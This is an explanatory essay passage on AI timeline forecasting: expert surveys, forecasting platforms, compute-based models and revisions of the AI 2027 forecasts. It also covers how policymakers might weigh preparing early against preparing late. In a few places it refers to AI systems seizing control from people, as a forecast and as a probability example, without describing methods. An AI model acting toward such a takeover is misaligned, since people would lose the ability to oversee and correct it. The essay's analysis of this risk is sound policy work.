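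Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, argues for combining the answers to both questions. On his reading, the median expert sees a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts disagreed widely about 2048, with the middle half of them giving probabilities from 1% to 60%.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. Respondents asked to name the year in which the chance would reach a given level gave earlier forecasts than those asked to give the chance for a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such effects can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

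A later survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024, included a question about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and Alpöge found a proof with Claude 28 years before that date.

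Most respondents to the survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expected AGI-like systems within a few years. They know more than most researchers about how governments would react, but their timelines may come from AI companies.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

Surveys are slow, and respondents seldom learn how accurate their forecasts were. On a platform such as Metaculus, people can revise a probability whenever they like, and each question has rules for deciding the outcome. Metaculus forecasts for two versions of AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues. Expert surveys and compute-based models moved in the same direction. This is some evidence that the shift is real, though the three methods aren't fully independent,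 because the people behind them read much of the same news.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute surveys the panel every month and devoted a round in April and May 2026 to timelines.

*Introducing LEAP* reported, as one of the panel's first results, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A reader objected that panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to events. Someone certain that the rapid scenario would not fully come true could still expect 23% of the panel to pick it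 as the closest match. The institute corrected its description, but a steward who had copied the first version into a risk assessment would have recorded a probability of rapid progress that the panellists had not given.

### Models built on compute

A compute-based model estimates how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) a capability requires. It then projects how fast effective compute will grow to find the date when it reaches that amount. Nobody knows the requirement, so the modellers run many simulations with different plausible values. If the capability arrives by 2030 in 40% of them, the model's probability of arrival by 2030 is 40%.

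Estimating the requirement is the hard part. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, originally relied on METR's time horizons for its model. But it is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August the group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers.

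The uplift method has a simple version. Let u be the present uplift, U the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and d the time in which u − 1 doubles. The wait is then

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings over 21 months, ending in May 2028.

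Estimates of the present uplift differ. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated 4. With Kokotajlo's other values unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and 4 moves it to September 2027. The doubling time matters just as much. If it were ten months, a starting uplift of 2 would put the date in early 2030.

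All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Halstead instead lowered the probabilities his model gave, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, because the model might be wrong in ways he hadn't thought of. Eli Lifland had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model, preferring 2030 for a similar milestone when the model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth.

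### How forecasters changed their minds

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known recent forecast. It is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but by publication the authors' medians were later than the scenario. A detailed story is also less likely to come true than a vague one. After publication, their dates moved later, then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the changes in spring 2026, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), reports those in November.

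| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario places the automation of AI research in 2027 |
| January 2026 | The authors' dates have moved to about 2030 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

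The rows describe different events, so they don't form a single series. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

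The November change was mainly due to METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, which implies that AI alone contributed a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the speed-up, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

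A model that gave a 4% probability to an outcome that then occurred may contain an error that also affects the simulations that matched the outcome. A search for the error reached no firm conclusion. The extrapolations also aren't independent of each other, because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic. If the true acceleration was near the bottom of METR's range, the outcome was much less surprising.

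Bayes' rule shows how far such a report should move a forecast. Suppose a steward gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and METR's finding is three times as likely if that is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. If the steward had already expected METR to find roughly this, most of the change should have come earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes this complaint about people who revised their timelines in November after ignoring what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. A second article about the same METR data should hardly move the odds.

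Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Forecasters who share evidence still disagree, partly because some of their judgement is hard to put into a model. In an explanation from the AI Futures Project, one author guesses that, outside the explicit parameters, his biggest difference from Kokotajlo over automated coders is "vibes".

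Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a more useful account of why he had changed his mind, because readers can see which observation caused the change even if they disagree about its size. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reports a factor of around 20. His probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 rose from 15% to 30%, according to a summary, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*.

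### The record of past predictions

In 1960, Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any job by 1985. In 1985, AI systems were still doing narrow tasks, such as XCON's checking of computer orders at DEC. A few years before that forecast, Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon was right that machines would master chess, but anyone who had planned around his date would have been thirty years early.

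In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade. They also concluded that experts' dates were no more consistent than other people's. AI Impacts, a research group, later found that this comparison depended on a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but the error doesn't affect their finding that the dates cluster 15 to 25 years ahead.

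Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict AI's results a year ahead. They expected about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best system scored 50%. They also underestimated results on a broad test of knowledge, though they were too optimistic about how quickly image classifiers would become resistant to deliberately altered images.

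The same thing happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 a year early. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Forecasters were bolder about a test of AI research skills described in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), where they expected AI to close most of the gap with the best human performance within a year.

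Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This suggests why recent benchmark forecasts and Simon's forecast may have erred in opposite directions. Developers can aim at a benchmark, and a system has to pass only that test, whereas Simon's forecast required machines to succeed at every job. The recent record is a good reason to raise short-range forecasts of measurable abilities, but it supports an earlier date for AGI only to the extent that those abilities turn into general ones.

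The grading of *AI 2027* raises a similar problem. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but that figure averages very different measures. A critic quoted at Second Thoughts pointed out that in an earlier grading, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmarks and data centres had raised the average. Revenue later moved ahead of the scenario's forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that the research speed-up, previously the weakest result, was five months ahead of schedule. A steward who worries about automated research should follow that measure and largely ignore the average.

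### When a forecast influences the outcome

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues note that compute-based models increasingly influence investment. Investors who believe AGI is close pay for more data centres, which give researchers more compute and may bring the date forward. If the promised systems then fail to appear, they may withdraw funding and delay AGI.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues accompanied their November forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause. If companies agreed to one, the superhuman AI researcher would probably not arrive in 2027, and the forecast would look mistaken even if it had been right about the technology. Forecasting what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as they have explicitly done since August, avoids this problem. Anyone who wants the actual probability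 must also estimate how likely a slowdown is. To use invented figures, if the event has a 55% chance of happening without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that rules it out, the overall probability is 44%.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, is more suspicious of forecasting as a whole. He argues that promises about AGI attract money and political attention because they are vague and concern a distant future, so nobody can check them now. He thinks they also make democratic regulation look obsolete and company founders look like the natural guardians of the technology. His argument is a good reason to be wary of AGI timelines from people who are raising money.

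It doesn't show that those dates are wrong. Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months, since what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. He scored short-range claims, which deep hype avoids, so his result is weak evidence about promises for 2035. A forecaster with a financial interest deserves more trust after making several checkable predictions for the next year and getting most of them right.

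### The yearly chance

The yearly chance is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. Statisticians call it the hazard rate. If a forecaster gives the event probability A by the start of a year and B by the end, the yearly chance is

(B − A) / (1 − A)

Greenblatt put the chance of "AI R&D parity" at 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. Parity is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. These forecasts imply a 14% chance that parity arrives in 2028 if it hasn't arrived before then. For Halstead's automated coder, this yearly chance averages about 24% until January 2030 and 13% over the following five years.

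The main argument for a fall like Halstead's is that compute can't keep growing at its present rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and Todd argued in 2025 that AI would either become transformative by about 2030 or start to improve more slowly. The AI Futures Project says its forecasts have a long tail partly because growth in compute and in the number of human researchers slows later on.

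Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 12% chance of being enough for AGI, given that earlier levels were not enough. While effective compute grows tenfold every year, the yearly chance of reaching AGI is 12%. If growth slows so that a tenfold increase takes four years, the yearly chance falls to about 3%.

Limits on funding alone would eventually force a slowdown. If the four largest cloud companies kept raising their capital spending by about 40% a year, the rate analysts expected for 2027, they would be spending more than $12 trillion in 2034, about a tenth of the world's current annual output. Investors probably wouldn't fund that much without enormous profits. But this calculation doesn't show that the slowdown would start in 2030 in particular, and a crash could bring it much sooner.

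The argument also assumes that progress depends mainly on compute. If AI can improve its own algorithms fast enough, effective compute could keep rising even if the number of chips grew slowly. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the yearly chance of reaching AGI may depend more on how many researchers are looking for that idea, and needn't fall much in 2030. Even with slower growth, developers would have more compute than before, and could use it to try many methods that are too expensive today.

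Regardless of compute, the yearly chance of AGI can fall because each year without it is evidence that AGI is hard to build. Suppose a steward thinks it equally likely that AGI is easy, with a constant yearly chance of 25%, or hard, with 1%. The combined chance for the first year is 13%. After five years without AGI, the easy case would look much less likely and the combined chance would be about 6%, even though the chance within each case hadn't changed. A similar effect may partly explain the results of *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey about computers with subjective experience, which is a different event from AGI. Its median estimates were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100, which imply that the yearly chance falls from nearly 3% in the 2030s to 0.7% after 2050.

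For example, if the yearly chance of AGI is 12% from 2027 to 2031 and 3% from 2032 onwards, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2031 is 0.88⁵, or 53%. That leaves a 47% chance that it arrives by then. Each later year multiplies the chance of no AGI by 0.97.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% |
| 2029 | 32% |
| 2031 | 47% |
| 2033 | 50% |
| 2040 | 60% |
| 2050 | 70% |

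The forecast's median arrival date for AGI is 2033, but the chance that it arrives in that year is only 1.5%. The most likely single year is 2027, and the average arrival date is around 2047. The chance of arrival is 47% within five years, only 23% over the next nineteen years, and 30% after 2050. Near arrival and a long wait are both likely, so arguing for one doesn't refute the other.

Suppose AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2032. The yearly chance is 3% from then on, so the median moves to 2054, 21 years later than it was five years before. The forecaster has followed the original forecast exactly, though the change would look like a retreat in a newspaper. If the yearly chance stayed at 3%, the median would remain about 22 years away however long people waited. Predictions that always put AGI some twenty years ahead, like many of those Armstrong and Sotala collected, can therefore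 be consistent, though they are not very useful.

The later date is much less reliable than the earlier one because it depends more on the assumed 3% yearly chance of AGI after 2031. Raising that chance to 6% would move today's median only from 2033 to 2032, but it would move the median for someone who reached 2032 without AGI from 2054 to 2043. By then the forecaster would also have five more years of evidence about AI progress, and should use it to revise the yearly chance before relying on either date.

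## Preparing too early and preparing too late

A steward who accepts the example forecast above, with its 32% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, still has to decide whether 32% is high enough to act on. That depends on how two possible mistakes compare: having no safeguards when they are needed, or building them years too soon. Many people who work on AI policy think the first mistake is so much worse that it settles the matter:

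1. If a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards are ready, the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible.
2. If the capability arrives late, early preparation has wasted only a limited amount of money and effort.
3. Nobody can rule out an early arrival.
4. So stewards should prepare for an early arrival.

Sarma and colleagues set out the cases for and against this argument. If transformative AI came in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulation would be chaotic, and countries with more coherent strategies would pull ahead. If it came in 2050, a government that had started preparing in the 2020s would have testing facilities, trained staff and monitoring systems earlier than it needed them, but they would still be useful.

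Preparing too early for a speculative scenario takes money and experts away from present problems. Badly designed rules can also discourage research, hinder open-source developers and restrict existing defensive uses of AI. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give nuclear power as an example. They think regulation made it too expensive to replace dirtier fuels, and that the resulting air pollution probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths.

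Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on the kind of preparation. It is close to true for a testing laboratory but may be false for a licensing law. Sarma and colleagues apply the argument most firmly to security, where they say policies should assume the shorter plausible timelines.

### A decision table

An example with invented figures shows how much the cost of premature rules affects the case for preparing early. Suppose preparing costs 10 units and reduces the loss from an early arrival from 100 to 40. A late arrival causes no loss because it leaves enough time to prepare later. In a second version, preparation includes rules that prove premature if the arrival is late, in which case they cost a further 20.

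| Choice | Total cost if arrival is early | Total cost if arrival is late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare now | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 |
| Prepare now, with rules | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 + 20 = 30 |

If p is the chance of early arrival, waiting costs 100p on average and preparing costs 10 + 40p. Preparing is cheaper when p is above 1 in 6, or about 17%. With the rules, the average cost of preparing is 30 + 20p, and the threshold rises to 37.5%. In general,

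threshold = L / (L + E)

where L is what preparing loses if the arrival is late, and E is what it saves if the arrival is early. Here E is 50, while L is 10 without the rules and 30 with them.

A steward who puts the chance of early arrival at 32% should therefore prepare but not adopt rules yet. Two people who agree completely about timelines can still disagree about early regulation if one expects premature rules to do more damage than the other does.

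In the table, the steward learns nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that it will be clear in a year whether the arrival is early, and that preparing then would still reduce the loss to 60. Waiting a year would cost 70 if the arrival is early and nothing if it is late, so preparing at once with the rules would be better only if the chance of an early arrival is above 60%. If preparing a year later reduced the loss only to 85, the threshold would be 40%. Waiting for information is therefore most attractive for measures that take effect quickly.

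Waiting for more information makes sense only if someone is gathering it. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), he and several members of Congress objected that the bill was aimed at future risks that nobody had observed. Requiring observed evidence is reasonable for gradual harms, provided that researchers have the access they need to find it. But clear evidence of the risk of a sudden catastrophe might not appear until the catastrophe happens.

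Stewards can also prepare partially. If the first 3 units of spending reduced the loss from an early arrival by 30, and the other 7 reduced it by another 30, the first 3 would be worth spending when the chance of an early arrival was above 10%, and the other 7 only when it was above 23%.

In the table, one loss of 100 also counts the same as ten losses of 10. A society can recover from ten wasted budgets, but perhaps not from a catastrophe. Giving the catastrophe a larger number is one way to account for this. If early arrival caused a loss of 1,000 without preparation and 400 with it, the threshold without rules would be only 1.7%.

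### Whether the argument can justify any spending

Sarma and colleagues object that if the assumed catastrophe is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero and any precaution seems justified. Winter and Bullock largely accept this conclusion, at least for spending. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to spend "almost unlimited" money, effort and political capital on becoming able to regulate competently. They write that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, the other 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over.

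That depends on how much good the measure does if it works. Suppose a $1 billion project has a 5% chance of success and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. To be worth a thousand times its cost, the project would have to lower the probability of the disaster by 20 percentage points if it succeeded. To break even, it would have to lower the probability by only 0.02 points. The stakes can therefore justify large sums, but not "almost unlimited" ones.

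If two safeguards need the same experts, the steward has to ask which would lower the risk more. High stakes don't help with that choice either, because both safeguards are meant to prevent the same disaster. Delay may also carry catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so anyone assessing a measure that slows AI has to weigh the disasters it might allow as well as those it avoids.

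Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of calculation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or a precise model, which poker players have. AI risk has neither, and estimates of it often differ by orders of magnitude.

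But a government that declines to estimate the chance of early arrival still has to act or wait, and waiting makes sense only if the chance is low. A rough estimate is also enough for using the table, such as whether the chance is above one in six. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is a stronger objection to the other figures. Nobody knows whether a given set of preparations would reduce the loss from 100 to 40 or only to 95, and in the second case the preparations would cost more than they could save.

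### Early rules and large firms

Legislators who act early may write rules for a technology that is about to change. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which covered digital home recorders. Personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite US encryption policy in the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a guaranteed way to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

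Critics of early regulation chose these cases, but other cases support regulating early. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration held up approval of thalidomide because its maker hadn't shown that it was safe. The following year, doctors elsewhere linked it to severe birth defects. The law she applied worked even though nobody had predicted the harm, because it required the manufacturer to provide evidence of safety, whereas the 1992 Act regulated a particular kind of device. A requirement for evidence is likely to stay useful longer than a technical specification, though it also delays products that turn out to be safe.

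Early rules can favour large firms too. A compliance bill of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, but exemptions don't help if a rule is meant to keep powerful AI in few hands, as with bans on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think such "nonproliferation" creates its own dangers. When many applications depend on the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, as they did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

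However, waiting doesn't guarantee better rules. Winter and Bullock warn that a government that hasn't built expertise may regulate harshly and incompetently once the danger is obvious. Rules written early with little knowledge should therefore be compared with rules written late in a hurry.

### The cost of false alarms

People who want early preparation usually have to warn others, and if nothing happens, the next warning may carry less weight. Some of the evidence for this comes from LeClerc and Joslyn's research on how the public responds to false alarms in weather forecasting, reported in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). People were more likely to trust and act on a warning of snow or icy roads if it came with a probability. These findings may apply only partly to AI, because people can check weather forecasts every day.

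False alarms can also harm the people who believe them. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how a faulty dam warning in July 2020 led a woman in rural Washington to prepare for a flood. With AI, the harm may be a bad career decision. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that people who expect AI to replace them within a few years may rush to make money instead of learning skills. If AI ends up making skilled people more productive, they will have missed an exceptionally good time to learn.

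AI developers have given warnings that later seemed excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that it is a mistake to hurry to deny the suspicion that people in AI safety raised a false alarm about some earlier GPT model, because the denial implies that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful.

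How much credibility a group should lose when the disaster it warned of doesn't happen depends on how likely it said the disaster was. Suppose a group warns every year of a 10% chance of disaster. Even if that figure is right, there is a 59% chance that five years will pass without one. After five such years, a listener who at first thought it equally likely that the true risk was 10% or zero should lower the chance that the group is right from 50% to 37%. If the group had instead said that disaster was certain within five years, it would have been wrong.

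People often react to weaker evidence than this. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed users, a reaction they call strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

Fear of losing credibility can also lead people to give too few warnings. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) report ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected to look alarmist and be blamed for wasted resources if nothing happened. If experts behave the same way, warnings to governments may be biased towards likely or familiar risks.

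In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus also worries about a future "boy-who-cried wolf situation", but he thinks AGI warnings have already done harm because governments believed them, came to covet AI, and started using unreliable systems in war. Stating a probability doesn't solve this problem, since even a modest chance of decisive power may tempt a government to race for it.

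### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a difficulty that applies to almost any new invention. Early on, a technology can still be controlled, but people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

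*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why a technology's effects become known late. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after companies have sold it widely and it has become part of social and economic life. By then firms have invested in it, workers have trained for it and customers depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

The dilemma makes both choices in the decision table less attractive. Early on, a steward doesn't know which safeguards will work, so preparation may reduce the loss by less than expected and the rules are more likely to be wrong. Waiting also carries a loss, even if the arrival is late. If entrenchment added 25 to the loss from imposing rules later, acting now would be worse than waiting by only 5 in the late case, instead of 30, and the threshold for acting now would fall from 37.5% to 9%.

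AI is in both stages at once. Chatbots are in the late stage, with many users and a large industry behind them, while abilities that developers haven't yet produced are in the early stage. A steward can study how people misuse today's models, but has much less evidence about a system that does research on its own. Each new generation of models restarts the dilemma for some harms.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He favoured decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to fix. Genus and Stirling find that writers who cite his dilemma often take up this advice but undervalue other parts of his answer, such as keeping several technical options open and moving in small steps. Collingridge was also wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. AI data centres closely fit this description. A company can withdraw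 a faulty model from its own servers within hours, but it can't recall copies the public has already downloaded.

He also described how energy planners could trap themselves. They expected demand to grow, built large power stations just in case, and then saw demand grow as consumers adjusted to the extra supply. Something similar could happen with AI if companies build data centres for expected demand and then cut prices to fill them. The resulting usage would seem to confirm the forecast, and the technology would be harder to change.

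### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose building resilience to harm, whatever its source and whenever it comes. They borrow a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and use it to mean acting in advance to make shocks less likely to cause harm and to limit the damage when they do. For example, software makers can defend against cyberattacks by paying people who report flaws and by installing fixes faster. Governments can defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

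They divide resilience measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds the capacity for good policy, including technical expertise in government and transparency from developers. The third provides direct protections, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They call the first three "no regret" policies. The fourth promotes competition and the open release of models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course, so this group, unlike the others, depends on what AI becomes and when.

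In the decision table, resilience helps whether advanced AI arrives early or late. Suppose a programme costs 10, prevents 12 units of ordinary damage whenever advanced AI comes, and reduces the loss from an early arrival only to 70. It is better than waiting at any probability of early arrival, because it prevents more damage than it costs even if AI arrives late. It is also better than the version of preparation with rules unless the chance of early arrival is above 64%. A steward who thinks early arrival very likely may still want stronger measures, and could combine them with resilience.

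People who reject the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's view can accept much of this. *AI is not normal technology* argues that their policy conclusions may be right because AI is abnormal, since defenders can't safely slow down if attackers' abilities are growing fast. It also objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan are more explicit that danger can come quickly. They expect AI to change the labour market slowly because firms have to reorganise around it, but attackers don't have to wait for that. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. Even so, they argue that restricting access to models would gain a few months at most, because openly available models are not far behind the best closed ones. They don't rule out precaution, but say it needs a stronger justification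 than a response to demonstrated harm does, particularly when resilience could address the same risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have followed so few of their recommendations. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government finds hard, while a president can restrict a few companies with a single order. This weakens the case for relying on resilience. A hospital that needs three years to replace its old software gets little protection from a policy that Congress hasn't yet funded, so a few months' delay may be worth more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow.

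Their position has since moved further. In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine learning conference that their framework was correct "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement broke with past patterns. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to get early warning of its effects. They write that resilience "must become central" and that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake. They still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had produced.

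## Which arrival date to plan for

A steward who has decided to prepare still has to choose projects, and most projects suit one arrival date better than another. A plan for containing a dangerous model with existing techniques is most useful if AGI arrives next year, while a programme that trains doctoral students is most useful if AGI arrives in the late 2030s. Planning for the most likely date ignores leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct.

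People choosing which arrival date to plan for should multiply each date's probability by how much good their work would do if AGI arrived then. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 70% chance of arriving later, and a year of someone's work would do three times as much good in the early case. The early case scores 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the late one 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so this person should plan for the early case even though it is less likely. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, when few researchers expected AGI soon. He thought people might be investing too little in early scenarios, because nobody would get a second chance to prepare for them.

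*Timelines to what*, a 2026 essay, applies the idea to someone who could take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful through the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If AGI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, skipping the degree would give seven ordinary years of work, and taking it would give five years worth 1.4 ordinary years each, so the two options would be equal.

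The essay then replaces the single date with probabilities for when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Ryan Greenblatt roughly endorsed 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. Starting work at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, slightly less than the 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 for taking the degree. But if work before 2029 has three times the leverage, starting at once scores 3 × 15 + 25 + 20 = 90, and the degree still scores 63.

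The multiplier of three comes from a survey on a slightly different question, and the essay says it may be totally wrong. But the options tie at a multiplier of only 1.2, so any larger advantage for early work favors skipping this particular degree.

### Reasons to favour an early or a late date

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists four reasons to concentrate on short timelines and five to concentrate on longer ones. Several of these reasons are opposing interpretations of the same fact.

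One consideration is how much the field will grow before AGI arrives. If AGI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its risks, so each person's work matters more. If it arrives late, there will be more money, more researchers and a better understanding of the problem. The effective altruism movement, which pays for much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would be between 6 and 55 times as large after 18 years. But governments and other funders would also have had 18 years to take an interest. If each doubling of the total effort brings the same benefit, a small group's contribution depends on its share of the total. A group whose resources triple while the whole field grows tenfold would do less than a third as much good as before.

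The choice also depends on how dangerous each arrival date would be. Many people expect an early arrival to be more dangerous because institutions would have less warning. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is 20% if AGI arrives early and 3% if it arrives late. If the chance of early arrival is 30%, the early case contributes 6 percentage points of risk and the late case 2.1. With these numbers, someone who wants to prevent a takeover should concentrate on the early case, an approach Delaney calls firefighting.

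But if an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster, there may be little anyone can do about it. People often assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases. If the curve is logistic, the standard choice, a little extra effort changes the chance of success p in proportion to p(1 − p), so it is about 25 times as effective when the chance is 50% as when it is 1%. People who consider early arrival nearly hopeless may therefore do better to work on a later one. So two people can agree that early arrival is more dangerous and still draw opposite conclusions about which date to plan for, depending on how dangerous they think it is.

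Short timelines are also easier to plan for, because the companies, techniques and politicians involved will probably be the ones we already know. In *AI timelines and strategies* (2015), Sarah Constantin assumed instead that powerful AI was many decades away, that at least one AI winter would come first, and that the institution that eventually built it probably didn't exist yet. She concluded that influencing the leading companies of 2015 mattered little compared with basic research and teaching. OpenAI started that December and Anthropic in 2021, so she was right that the leaders would change, but this happened within a few years and without an AI winter. Google was a leader in 2015 and still is.

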